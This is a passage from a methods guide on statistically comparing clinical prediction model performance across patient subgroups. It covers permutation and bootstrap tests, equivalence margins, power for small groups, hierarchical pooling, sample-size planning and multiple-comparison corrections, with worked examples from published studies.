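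Suppose the slope is 1 in the comparator and 0.6 in the subgroup, and predictions of 10% are correct in both. In the subgroup, patients with a predicted risk of 2% then have a true risk of 3.9%, and those with a predicted risk of 40% have a true risk of 25%. The subgroup's O/E ratio could still be close to 1.

The coefficient *c* is the difference between the groups at *L* = 0, a predicted risk of 50%, which few patients may have. If the analyst first subtracts the log-odds of a typical risk from *L*, *c* becomes the difference at that risk, which is easier to interpret. To compare only the average level of the predictions, the analyst fixes the slope at 1 and leaves out the interaction. A likelihood-ratio test of *c* and *e* together checks for any difference in level or slope.

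The guide *Investigating Heterogeneity of Effects and Associations Using Interaction Terms* describes interactions between three or more variables as very difficult to interpret. For a subgroup such as young women, setting *G* to 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else is simpler than including separate interactions for age and sex.

### Bootstrapping the difference

The percentile bootstrap also works for a difference between groups. The analyst resamples each group separately, subtracts one group's result from the other's in each round, and uses percentiles of these differences as the confidence limits.

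If some patients have records in both groups, for example because they had X-rays on both machines, the analyst should resample whole patients from the combined data so that the bootstrap accounts for the correlation between the groups. The bootstrap still fails in a subgroup whose results are all successes or all failures.

A two-sided *p*-value is roughly twice the share of differences that fall on the opposite side of zero from the observed difference. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested in one direction only, so they did not double the share. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, they found an AUPRC of 0.618 (0.560 to 0.673) in White patients and 0.444 (0.232 to 0.634) in Black patients, 24 of whom died. They called the difference significant at the 5% level. Standard errors recovered from the two intervals give a two-sided *p*-value of about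 0.10.

A one-sided test is reasonable if the protocol names the direction in advance and a gap the other way would not matter, but an audit usually needs to detect worse performance in either group. The AUPRC is also a poor choice here because it depends on prevalence, and 9% of the Black patients died compared with 11% of the White patients. The AUROCs were much closer than the AUPRCs, at 0.86 and 0.89.

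### Why a plain permutation test can mislead

A permutation test also works for any measure. The analyst shuffles the group labels among all the patients and recalculates the difference, perhaps 1,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Because shuffling mixes the groups completely, the test is exact only if the groups are alike in every respect, including prevalence and case mix. Real subgroups rarely are, and an analyst usually wants to know only whether the model's performance differs.

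DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, simulated two groups of 200 people, with a prevalence of 80% in one and 20% in the other, and a model with a sensitivity of 90% in both. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of simulations, but the plain permutation test found a difference in 12.2%.

This happens because shuffling evens out the number of cases in each group. The real groups have about 160 and 40 cases, so the standard error of the difference in sensitivity is √(0.09/160 + 0.09/40), or 5.3 percentage points. After shuffling, each group has about 100 cases and the standard error is 4.2 points. A difference therefore counts as significant at about 8.3 points, when the threshold should be 10.4.

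DiCiccio and colleagues solve this by studentizing the difference, which means dividing it by its standard error:

1. Calculate the observed difference and divide it by its standard error.
2. Shuffle the group labels, calculate the new difference, and divide it by the standard error in the shuffled data.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
4. For a two-sided *p*-value, take the share of shuffles whose result is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

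In the same simulation, this test had a false-positive rate of 4.9%. The paper's printed algorithm counts the shuffles with a smaller result than the observed one, so analysts who write their own code should follow step 4 instead.

The paper also tested FairTest, an open-source package that uses plain permutation to look for correlations between a protected characteristic and a model's errors. In one simulation, the errors were uncorrelated with the characteristic but varied much more when its value was low. FairTest reported a correlation in 75% of runs, and the studentized test did so in 4.3%.

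For sensitivity, analysts can also shuffle the group labels only among patients with the disease, which keeps the number of cases in each group fixed. For the AUROC, they can shuffle the labels separately among patients with and without the outcome. But that test is exact only if patients with the same outcome have the same mix of characteristics in both groups. If one group's cases are more severe, analysts still need to studentize the test statistic.

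The standard error can come from a formula, such as DeLong's, or from a bootstrap. Bootstrapping 1,000 times for each of 1,000 shuffles takes about a million calculations. DiCiccio and colleagues' software bootstraps only the observed difference and divides each shuffled difference by the standard deviation of all the shuffled differences. This takes about 2,000 calculations and gives nearly the same result. Sutariya and Petersen's package uses formulas where they exist.

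DiCiccio and colleagues recommend the permutation test over the bootstrap, which had a false-positive rate of 10.8% in their simulation. But they tested the basic bootstrap, which had the worst coverage in André and colleagues' comparison, so the percentile version may do better. The theory behind the studentized test assumes large samples, and the test breaks down if the standard error is zero. It also gives no interval, so authors who use it should add a bootstrap interval for the difference.

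### Recovering a test from published intervals

Readers can often test a difference that the original study did not test. *Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) explains how to do this from two estimates and their 95% confidence intervals. The reader calculates each standard error from the width of its interval and enters both in the general formulas. For ratios, the reader first takes logarithms of the estimates and their confidence limits.

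Their example comes from trials of hormone replacement therapy to prevent fractures. In trials where the women's average age was under 60, the relative risk of a fracture with treatment was 0.67 (0.46 to 0.98). In trials of older women it was 0.88 (0.71 to 1.08).

| Step | Younger women | Older women |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the relative risk | −0.400 | −0.128 |
| Logarithms of the limits | −0.777 to −0.020 | −0.343 to 0.077 |
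| Width divided by 3.92 | 0.193 | 0.107 |

The difference between the logarithms is −0.273, with a standard error of √(0.193² + 0.107²) = 0.221. This gives a *z* of −1.24 and a *p*-value of 0.2. The younger women's relative risk is therefore exp(−0.273) = 0.76 times the older women's, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.17. The same steps work for comparing two O/E ratios.

The method requires large samples and groups with no patients in common. Altman and Bland warn against using it to compare a subset with the whole group. For sensitivity, specificity and the O/E ratio, readers can calculate the value for the remaining patients by subtracting the subgroup's counts from the whole sample's. They can't do this for the AUROC, which depends on how patients rank against each other. When published intervals for proportions are clearly asymmetric, readers can put the limits into Newcombe's formula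 for a difference.

Rounding can also make the result useless. Bissoto and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 ± 0.01 in men and 0.85 ± 0.01 in women. The *p*-value recovered from these figures is 0.17. But before rounding, the difference could have been anything from 0 to 0.02, and each ± 0.01 anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true *p*-value could be close to 1 or below 0.0001. This check is possible when authors publish AUROCs to three decimals.

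### Significant in one group but not in the other

In the fracture trials, the benefit was significant in younger women (*p* = 0.03) but not in older women (*p* = 0.22), yet the direct test found no good evidence of a difference between the two groups. Concluding from the two *p*-values that the treatment works only in younger women is the mistake Gelman and Stern (2006) describe in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Their point goes beyond the familiar one that 0.05 is an arbitrary threshold.

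Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) illustrates the problem with *p*-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would ignore the first result and consider the second very strong evidence. The corresponding *z* values are 1.28 and 2.81, which differ by only 1.53. If the results come from two separate experiments of the same size, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each result, so the difference has a *z* of 1.53/1.41 = 1.08 and a *p*-value of 0.28.

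Authors can make the same mistake with subgroup tables when they compare each row with a fixed target. In the heart surgery example, the O/E ratio is significantly above 1 in women (*p* = 0.02) and exactly 1 in men, but the *p*-value for the difference is 0.10. The data therefore do not establish that calibration differs between the sexes, although an author might report that the model is miscalibrated in women but not in men. The data do show that the model underestimates risk in women, and the hospital should act on that whatever the result in men.

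### A heart disease model for people who use stimulants

In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the records of 6,940 adults in the University of Pennsylvania's health system to develop a model that predicts whether a patient will develop ischemic heart disease, cerebrovascular disease or heart failure within three years. They report that the model ranked patients by risk slightly less accurately among White patients than among Black patients.

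| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,443 | 4,109 |
| Event count (approximate) | 506 | 1,475 |
| AUROC | 0.689 | 0.712 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.662 to 0.716 | 0.696 to 0.728 |
| Recovered standard error | 0.0138 | 0.0082 |

Harris and colleagues write that the confidence intervals "overlapped substantially" and that their subgroup findings "support the equitable performance of the model", but they do not report a test of the difference. Altman and Bland's method gives a difference of 0.023, with an interval from about −0.008 to 0.054 and a *p*-value of about 0.15.

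The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with an AUROC that is 0.054 lower in White patients. A shortfall of that size would be about a quarter of the 0.212 by which the model's AUROC in Black patients exceeds chance. The interval excludes a much larger shortfall in White patients, and any shortfall of more than 0.008 in Black patients. These limits are useful for assessing fairness and are more specific than the statement about overlap.

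The paper also gives an AUROC of 0.734 (0.717 to 0.750) for men. This interval does not overlap the one for White patients, which ends at 0.716, so the statement about overlap does not hold for every pair. But comparing men with White patients is not very informative about fairness, because White men belong to both groups and the comparison mixes race with sex. The natural comparison is between men and women, but the AUROC for women appears only in the paper's supplement.

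The O/E ratios of 1.00 in Black, White, female and male patients are weaker evidence than they seem. The authors interpret them as no systematic over- or underprediction in any group, but they calculated the ratios on the data they had used to develop the model, and the model includes sex and Black race as predictors. Ordinary logistic regression makes the predicted and observed totals in those data equal for any group that has its own yes-or-no predictor. The ratio therefore had to be 1 in women, men and Black patients, and close to 1 in White patients, who make up 86% of the non-Black patients. Only an evaluation on new patients can show whether calibration differs between these groups.

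The model had no separate predictor for the 261 patients who used both drugs. Their O/E ratio was 1.21, which suggests that the model underestimated their risk. (The paper's methods section describes ratios above 1 as overprediction, but its results section interprets this one correctly.) The interval was very wide and included 1. The data are too sparse to establish a problem in this group or to rule one out.

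### Showing that performance is similar

A non-significant difference is not evidence of similar performance, although many doctors read it that way. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Crossing the null does not mean "no effect"*, surveyed internal medicine physicians about treatment effects whose confidence intervals included zero effect, and fewer than 20% correctly identified a non-zero effect. Hemming and Taljaard (2021), in *Why proper understanding of confidence intervals and statistical significance is important*, advise researchers to describe the range of effects the data support rather than conclude that a result is "non-statistically significant".

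An equivalence test can provide evidence of similarity. Before the analysis, the researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference in performance that would matter clinically. They claim similarity only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions. The next table applies a margin of 5 percentage points to differences in sensitivity. The first two rows are from the invented hospital, and the others show what larger evaluations might find.

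| Comparison | Difference | Interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable and fixed machines | −15.6 | −26.7 to −6.2 | Worse by more than the margin |
| Women and men | −4.0 | −11.3 to 3.0 | Neither a difference nor similarity established |
| 82% and 87%, 600 cases per group | −5.0 | −9.1 to −0.9 | Worse, but possibly by less than the margin |
| 85.0% and 86.2%, 10,000 cases per group | −1.2 | −2.2 to −0.2 | Significantly worse, but similar for clinical purposes |
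| 85% and 85%, 2,000 cases per group | 0.0 | −2.2 to 2.2 | Similar |

At the invented hospital, the model's performance does not differ significantly between women and men, but the hospital cannot claim that it is similar in both. A shortfall of 11 points would mean about 20 more missed cases among the hospital's 180 women with pneumonia. In the largest evaluation, the difference is significant but too small to matter.

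Sometimes only a shortfall in the subgroup matters, for example when a hospital wants to know whether a model works as well on a new scanner as on the old one. Researchers can then use a non-inferiority test, which requires only that the lower limit of the confidence interval for the difference is above minus the margin.

Many equivalence studies use a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. A 95% interval is stricter, with 2.5% at each end. The choice would decide the result for the stimulant model if the margin were 0.05 for the AUROC. The 95% interval extends to 0.054, so the claim of similarity would fail. The 90% interval runs from −0.003 to 0.049, so the claim would succeed, but by less than the rounding error in the published figures. A protocol should therefore specify the confidence level as well as the margin.

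The margin should be based on the consequences for patients. For sensitivity, researchers can ask clinicians how many more cases per 100 the model would have to miss in a subgroup before they would use it differently there. A margin for the AUROC is harder to set, because a difference of 0.05 does not translate directly into missed cases or false alarms. A claim of similar performance is easier to judge if it concerns sensitivity and specificity at the threshold clinicians use.

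For two O/E ratios, the margin should be a ratio too, such as 0.80 to 1.25, which is symmetrical on the logarithmic scale. In the heart surgery example, the women's O/E ratio divided by the men's has an interval from 0.92 to 2.45, which extends far above that margin.

Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can make almost any difference look acceptable. With a margin of 12 points, the invented hospital could call the model's sensitivity similar in women and men, even though the true sensitivity could be 11 points lower in women.

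## Small subgroups: precision, power and pooling

The fewer events a subgroup has, the more likely its comparison is to establish neither a difference nor similarity, as happened with women and men at the invented hospital. Researchers can calculate in advance how many events they need, which is often more than their whole dataset contains.

### How many events a precise estimate needs

Rearranging the simple interval formula gives the number of patients with the disease needed to estimate a sensitivity *p* to within *h* on either side:

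*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*h*²

For a sensitivity of 80% and an interval of 5 percentage points either way, this is 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or 246 patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 10%, the hospital has to evaluate about 2,460 patients in the subgroup to find them. If the subgroup makes up 5% of all patients, the whole evaluation needs about 49,200. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many patients.

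Sensitivity is estimated only from cases, so a subgroup of 100 patients with a prevalence of 50% (50 cases) gives a more precise estimate than one of 2,000 with a prevalence of 1% (20 cases). When comparing two groups, Roy and colleagues treat the number of cases in the smaller group as the effective sample size.

### Why real gaps go undetected

Comparing two groups takes more cases than estimating one result, because both results contain chance error. For true sensitivities *A* and *B*, a direct test at the 5% level has 80% power with this many cases in each group:

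*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*A*(1 − *A*) + *B*(1 − *B*))/(*A* − *B*)²

The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 70% in one group and 80% in the other requires about 290 cases per group. An analyst who waits for the two confidence intervals to separate needs about 480 per group.

Subgroups are usually smaller than their comparators. Suppose the true sensitivity is 70% in a subgroup with 20 cases and 80% in a comparator with 500. The standard error of the difference is √(0.21/20 + 0.16/500), or 10.4 percentage points, so an observed gap must be about 20 points or more to be statistically significant. Because the true gap is 10 points, only 16% of evaluations would observe one that large. The next table varies the number of cases in the subgroup and keeps everything else the same.

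| Cases in the subgroup | Power | Smallest significant gap | Average gap when significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 20 points | 26 points |
| 50 | 32% | 13 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 53% | 10 points | 14 points |
| 220 | 80% | 7 points | 11 points |
| 500 | 96% | 5 points | 10 points |

These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough for 20 cases. If the model finds exactly 400 of the comparator's 500 cases, the two-sample *z* test is significant when the model finds 12 or fewer of the subgroup's 20, which happens 23% of the time. A test that uses each group's own standard error requires 11 or fewer, which happens 11% of the time, so power is poor with either test.

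A larger comparison group would barely increase power, because the subgroup's 20 cases account for 97% of the variance of the difference. Even with an unlimited comparison group, power would stay at about 16%, and reaching 80% would take about 165 subgroup cases.

### Why significant gaps in small groups are exaggerated

The second problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that significant gaps in small subgroups tend to overstate the true gap. With 20 cases, the hospital gets a significant result only when chance makes the observed gap at least about twice the true one, so the significant gaps average 26 points, 2.6 times the true gap. With 220 cases, they average only 1.1 times the true gap. The estimates as a whole are unbiased, but selecting the significant ones exaggerates the gap for any reader who looks only at the flagged rows.

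Picking out the worst subgroup has the same effect. If a model's true sensitivity is 80% in each of ten subgroups of 20 cases, the lowest of the ten observed sensitivities averages about 66%.

Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared two models that predict death in hospital for intensive care patients. The study scored each of 158 subgroups on its death rate and the absolute difference between the models' AUROCs. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, 0.307, but the group was too small for adequate power. Cardiac patients of all ages scored 0.193, with an interval from 0.163 to 0.223, and were the only adequately powered subgroup with a statistically distinguishable result. An absolute difference cannot be negative, so chance error tends to inflate such scores, especially in small groups.

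A significant gap in a small subgroup is therefore a good reason to evaluate the model on new patients, but the size of the gap is a poor estimate of the harm. The new estimate should be used alone, because averaging it with the first would keep part of the first estimate's exaggeration.

Roy and colleagues examined how far significance depends on group size, using synthetic data for 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics. They ranked the characteristics by how often each produced a significant gap. This ranking correlated at 0.56 with the size of the gap, and at 0.78 with the gap divided by its minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap the test could reliably find. Whether a subgroup's gap is significant therefore depends partly on how much data the subgroup has.

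Authors can help readers by printing the minimum detectable gap in each row, which for 80% power is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. At the invented hospital, this gap is 10 percentage points for women against men and 12.5 for the portable X-ray machine against the fixed one. The lack of a flag for women is therefore weak evidence against a gap below 10 points. Calculating power for the observed gap instead adds no information, because the result depends only on the *p*-value.

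### Reporting, withholding or combining small groups

The simplest choice is to report the small group with its wide interval. If a model finds 16 of 20 cases, its sensitivity is 80%, with a Wilson interval from 58% to 92%. That interval still makes a sensitivity of 50% implausible, and other researchers can add the counts to their own. Five hospitals with the same result would together have found 80 of 100 cases, with an interval from 71% to 87%. However, some readers will ignore the interval and quote only the 80%.

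Many authors instead set a minimum group size and leave out smaller groups. This removes unreliable estimates, but it always excludes the same people, those in the smallest groups. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) split a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients by sex, four age bands and four ethnic groups. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were in the oldest age band, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. A minimum of 10 patients would remove 8 of the 32 subgroups, and a minimum of 25 would remove nearly half.

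Subgroups run short of patients sooner in smaller datasets. *Demographic subgroup-aware analysis of blood pressure predictive models* (Kolawole, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divided 2,315 intensive care patients into 56 combinations of age, race and sex, with an average of 41 patients in each. Only 75 patients were Asian and 40 were aged 18 to 25, so if age and race were unrelated, the data would contain one or two Asian patients in that age group. The study measured the average error in predicted blood pressure, which uses every patient. The shortage would be worse for sensitivity, which uses only patients who have the outcome being predicted.

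Withholding an estimate is reasonable when the measure is undefined or when privacy rules forbid publishing very small counts. If one patient in ten has the outcome, about half of all groups of six patients contain no events, so sensitivity cannot be calculated for them. The subgroup's row should still appear, with the number of patients and the reason for the blank, because readers may assume from a missing row that nobody found a problem.

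Combining small groups gives a narrower confidence interval, but the interval is for an average that may not describe any of the groups. Ethnic categories are the most common case. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) examined five risk scores in 418,000 emergency department visits, using 26 detailed groups instead of the usual broad categories. According to Medical Xpress (2023), performance often differed more within a broad category than between categories. Such comparisons have to account for chance, because results vary more in smaller groups.

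Chance is a weaker explanation for a performance gap when the groups are larger. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (2026) evaluated the American Heart Association's equations for predicting cardiovascular disease. It measured mean calibration by comparing observed with predicted risk, with an ideal value of 1.

| Group | Patients | Mean calibration | 95% confidence interval |
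|---|---|---|---|
| All Asian patients | 110,855 | 1.18 | 1.14 to 1.21 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 | 1.24 to 1.56 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 | 1.19 to 1.40 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 | 1.02 to 1.11 |
| Southeast Asian | 5,197 | 1.04 | 0.91 to 1.19 |
| Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.95 |

The Korean result is 1.31 times the Filipino one (*p* < 0.0001, tested on the logarithmic scale). A table with a single row for Asian patients would show 1.18, which is wrong for both groups. Adding Pacific Islanders to that row would be more harmful, because their error is in the opposite direction. The combined figure, weighted by patient numbers, would be about 1.16, and a correction based on it would make their predictions worse.

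Combining subgroups does not always hide a problem. *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* (2025) studied more than 361,000 patients and found calibration slopes close to 1 across detailed Asian and Hispanic subgroups. It interprets the fact that most intervals included 1 as a sign of excellent calibration, but this is good evidence only where the intervals are narrow. The two studies are also compatible, because a model with a slope of 1 can still predict too high or too low on average.

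Authors who combine groups should decide which ones to combine before seeing the results, and for a reason relevant to the model, such as a shared scanner or a similar form of the disease. They should also publish the counts for each group. A row labelled "other" combines groups without such a reason, and its result cannot guide the care of anyone in it.

Collecting more data is the only remedy that adds information about the group, and it costs the most. In the earlier example, the subgroup would need 220 cases instead of 20 to reach 80% power. A hospital can save effort by recruiting extra patients from the subgroup or by pooling records with other hospitals. If it recruits extra patients because they have the disease, the sensitivity remains valid provided they are typical cases, but the predictive values and the O/E ratio need correcting for the artificial prevalence.

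### Borrowing information from other groups

Between reporting a group alone and merging it with others lies a compromise, which is to let the other groups influence its estimate. Hierarchical models do this by assuming that the true results of all groups are scattered around a common average, usually in a bell-shaped curve. The analyst estimates the average and the spread from the data and then moves each group's result toward the average. In the empirical Bayes version that Herlihy and colleagues tested, the estimate is:

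average + *w* × (group's own result − average), where *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + SE²)

The spread *τ* is the standard deviation of the true results across groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's own result. A precise result has a *w* close to 1, so pooling hardly changes it.

Suppose a model's average sensitivity is 85%, *τ* is 5 percentage points, and the model finds 12 of 20 cases (60%) in one subgroup. The standard error, calculated from the average sensitivity, is 8 points, so *w* is 25/(25 + 64) = 0.28 and the estimate moves from 60% to 78%. If the 60% came from 320 cases, *w* would be 0.86 and the estimate would be 63%.

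Structured regression, the method proposed by Herlihy and colleagues, also uses what the groups have in common. It has four steps:

1. Calculate each group's result in the ordinary way.
2. Describe each group by its sex, age band, ethnicity and exact combination of the three, and by averages such as the number of hospital visits in the previous year.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the groups' results from these features, with more weight on precise results and a penalty on large coefficients.
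4. Use the regression's prediction as the estimate for each group.

The estimate for older Hispanic women therefore draws on the results for other women, other older patients and other Hispanic patients. The regression reproduces the ordinary results exactly when there is no penalty and gives every group the same average when the penalty is very strong. The analyst chooses a strength in between by cross-validation, checking how well each setting predicts data left out of the fit.

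The researchers tested the method on 73,988 hospital admissions of diabetes patients, using a model that predicted readmission within 30 days. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions and compared each sample's estimates of six performance measures with the values in the full data, which they treated as the truth. Structured regression was much more accurate than the ordinary estimates, especially in groups of 25 patients or fewer. Empirical Bayes and a related method, the James-Stein estimator, did about as well, but the researchers knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them.

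Standard formulas give intervals that are too narrow for structured regression, because its penalty biases the estimates by design. The researchers instead used a special bootstrap, whose coverage was close to the stated level and whose intervals were up to 20% narrower than ordinary intervals. Narrowing an ordinary interval by 20% would take about 56% more patients, so the gain is useful but much smaller than the gain from having 60 patients instead of 6. An older Bayesian method gave even narrower intervals, but their coverage was well below the stated level.

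Even after borrowing, the intervals for the false negative rate (1 minus sensitivity) were wide and overlapped for most groups, and a test detected no variation between groups. Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the samples were too small to show whether the rate differed, not that the model performed equally well across groups. In the same data, the false positive rate differed clearly between groups (*p* < 0.001). That rate is calculated from patients who were not readmitted. They are the large majority, so their greater number probably explains part of the contrast.

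Borrowing can hide the group an audit is meant to find, because it uses the other groups as a guide to this one. That fails if the group is different for a reason the others do not share. Suppose the true sensitivity in the subgroup with 20 cases is 60%. The hierarchical estimate of 78% has a 95% interval from about 70% to 86%, which excludes 60%, while the Wilson interval for the subgroup alone, 39% to 78%, includes it. With a *τ* of 5 points, a true sensitivity 25 points below the average is almost impossible under the hierarchical model, so the analysis attributes most of the shortfall to chance.

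The good coverage in the diabetes study does not rule this out, because it was an average over all groups, and a few unusual groups could have had poor coverage without changing it much. In a second dataset, of speech recognition programs, structured regression moved the estimated error rate for Black men, the worst-served group, toward the mean. The estimate moved further when the analysis counted the 105 speakers instead of their 4,282 recordings.

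A subgroup table should therefore print the borrowed estimate beside the group's own result and interval, not in place of them. If an apparent gap disappears in the borrowed estimate, that means such a gap would be surprising given the other groups, but there are still only 20 cases from this group.

### Planning an evaluation that can report on subgroups

Older advice for evaluating a model on new data was to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider these numbers only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on the spread of its predictions. Users of their free program *pmvalsampsize* enter the expected outcome frequency, AUROC, calibration and distribution of predicted risks, and the widest acceptable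 confidence interval for each measure. The program calculates a sample size for each measure, and the study needs the largest of these.

The example is a model that predicts deterioration in adults admitted to hospital with covid-19. Its expected AUROC is 0.77, and 43% of patients deteriorate.

| Measure | Target interval width | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| O/E ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
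| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

(The printed command has a width of 0.12 for the O/E ratio, which would require about 1,400 patients. The result of 423 matches the 0.22 in the text.)

The 949 patients are enough only for estimates in the whole sample. A subgroup with 5% of them has about 47 patients and 20 events. Newcombe's standard error gives an AUROC interval about 0.27 wide, and an O/E ratio of 1 would have an interval from 0.72 to 1.39. Meeting the original targets in that subgroup would take about 19,000 patients in total, if its outcome frequency and spread of risks were the same as in the whole sample.

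In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) ask for calibration measures with confidence intervals in the whole dataset and "ideally" in key subgroups too. To plan for this, researchers can run the sample size calculation separately for each subgroup, using that group's outcome frequency. In *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2024) cover measures that depend on a decision threshold, such as sensitivity.

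All these calculations need a guess at the model's performance, and that guess is least reliable for an understudied group. Analysts can repeat the calculation with several values. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) replace the single guess with a range of plausible values, each weighted by its probability.

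For an existing dataset, the researcher can reverse the calculation to find the expected interval width in each subgroup before paying for access or looking at results. If a subgroup's expected interval is too wide to support any conclusion, the protocol can specify that its results will be reported descriptively, without a test.

### Planning the data used to develop a model

Small groups also cause trouble earlier, when researchers fit the model. With few patients of one kind, the model's predictions for such patients depend heavily on chance. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, show how to predict this uncertainty in advance. Fisher's information measures how precisely a dataset determines a model's coefficients. They split it into the number of patients, *n*, and the average information from one patient, *I*, which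 gives:

variance of a patient's predicted log-odds = *x* *I*⁻¹ *x*′/*n*

Here *x* is the list of the patient's characteristics. The researcher calculates *I* once, from existing or simulated data and an assumed model, and can then find the expected interval around any patient's risk for any sample size. The free program *pmstabilityss* does the calculation.

They applied it to a model that predicts acute kidney injury in intensive care. With ethnicity among the predictors, the usual minimum sample size for developing the model was 795 patients, of whom about 20 would be Asian. The 95% intervals around predicted risks would then average 35 percentage points wide for Asian patients and 13 for White patients. The overall average of 17 obscures how wide the intervals are for Asian patients, because 72% of the patients were White. Interval width is roughly inversely proportional to the square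 root of the sample size, so reducing the Asian average to 13 points would take around 5,800 patients in total.

Leaving ethnicity out made the intervals equally wide in both groups, at 17 points with 511 patients. This is the most extreme form of borrowing, because the model assumes that ethnicity makes no difference once the other predictors are known. If that assumption is false, the predictions for Asian patients are precise but wrong, and only an evaluation with enough Asian patients would show the error.

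How narrow an interval needs to be depends on the decision. In a second example, a model for foot ulcers in people with diabetes, the 2.1% of patients with all three of the model's risk factors had a risk of 49%. With a sample of 453 patients, the interval around that risk would run from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every interval to 10 percentage points would require 9,126 patients. But doctors would offer preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, and the whole interval is far above that, so a larger sample would not change treatment in this group.

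*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Whittle, Riley and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to continuous outcomes. For a model of children's lung capacity in liters, earlier guidance required 237 participants, which would leave some predictions with intervals 0.51 liters wide. Keeping every interval to 0.3 liters or less required 694 participants. With the 654 children in an existing dataset, the average width was 0.122 liters for girls and 0.125 for boys, but this was an easy test of equal precision because the dataset had almost as many girls as boys. Whittle and colleagues caution that equal precision is only one aspect of fairness, and that biased data or unequal outcomes can undermine fairness even when every interval is narrow.

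## Setting flags when many subgroups are compared

If there are no true gaps, a table of 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false flag. The overlap rule lowers this to about 11% for equally precise groups, but its strictness varies with the group sizes. A multiplicity correction applies the same known standard to every row.

Subgroups in the same table usually share patients, so their tests are not independent. A 5% test still gives one false flag per 20 comparisons on average, but the false flags tend to cluster. If chance makes the model miss several young women, the rows for women, for young patients and for young women may all get a false flag.

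The analyst also has to count the comparisons correctly. Comparing women with men is the same test as comparing men with women, so the invented hospital's first table has four rows but only two comparisons. Testing 20 subgroups on sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC makes 60 comparisons, unless the protocol limits flags to one measure and the other two are reported without them.

### Three corrections applied to five p-values

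Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.04 and 0.30. Without a correction, the first four would get flags.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.01 here, and flags every p-value at or below that threshold, leaving two flags.

Holm's correction relaxes the limit as it goes:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on.
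3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit, and flag all those before it.

The limit can rise because, if the first flag is correct, only four remaining comparisons could produce a false one. Holm's correction gives three flags here. It never gives fewer flags than Bonferroni and offers the same protection against false ones, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except that readers can check it in their heads.

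The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out for subgroup flags, starts from the other end:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the *k*-th p-value a limit of *k* × 0.05/5.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its limit.
4. Flag it and every smaller p-value, even one that is above its own limit.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
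|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01: flag | 0.010: flag | 0.01: flag |
| 0.008 | 0.01: flag | 0.0125: flag | 0.02: flag |
| 0.012 | 0.01: no flag | 0.0167: flag | 0.03: flag |
| 0.04 | 0.01: no flag | 0.025: stop | 0.04: flag |
| 0.30 | 0.01: no flag | Not reached | 0.05: no flag |

Software usually prints adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. Bonferroni multiplies each p-value by 5. Holm multiplies the smallest by 5, the next by 4, and so on. Benjamini-Hochberg multiplies the *k*-th smallest by 5/*k*. The software then adjusts any values that end up in the wrong order. The third p-value, 0.012, becomes 0.06, 0.036 or 0.02 respectively, so a table has to include the name of the correction.

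### Which error to control

Bonferroni and Holm limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false flag in the table, to 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are false, averaged over many audits. With a limit of 10%, about one flag in ten may be false. If no subgroup has a true gap, every flag is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out. The two rates therefore differ only when some gaps are real.

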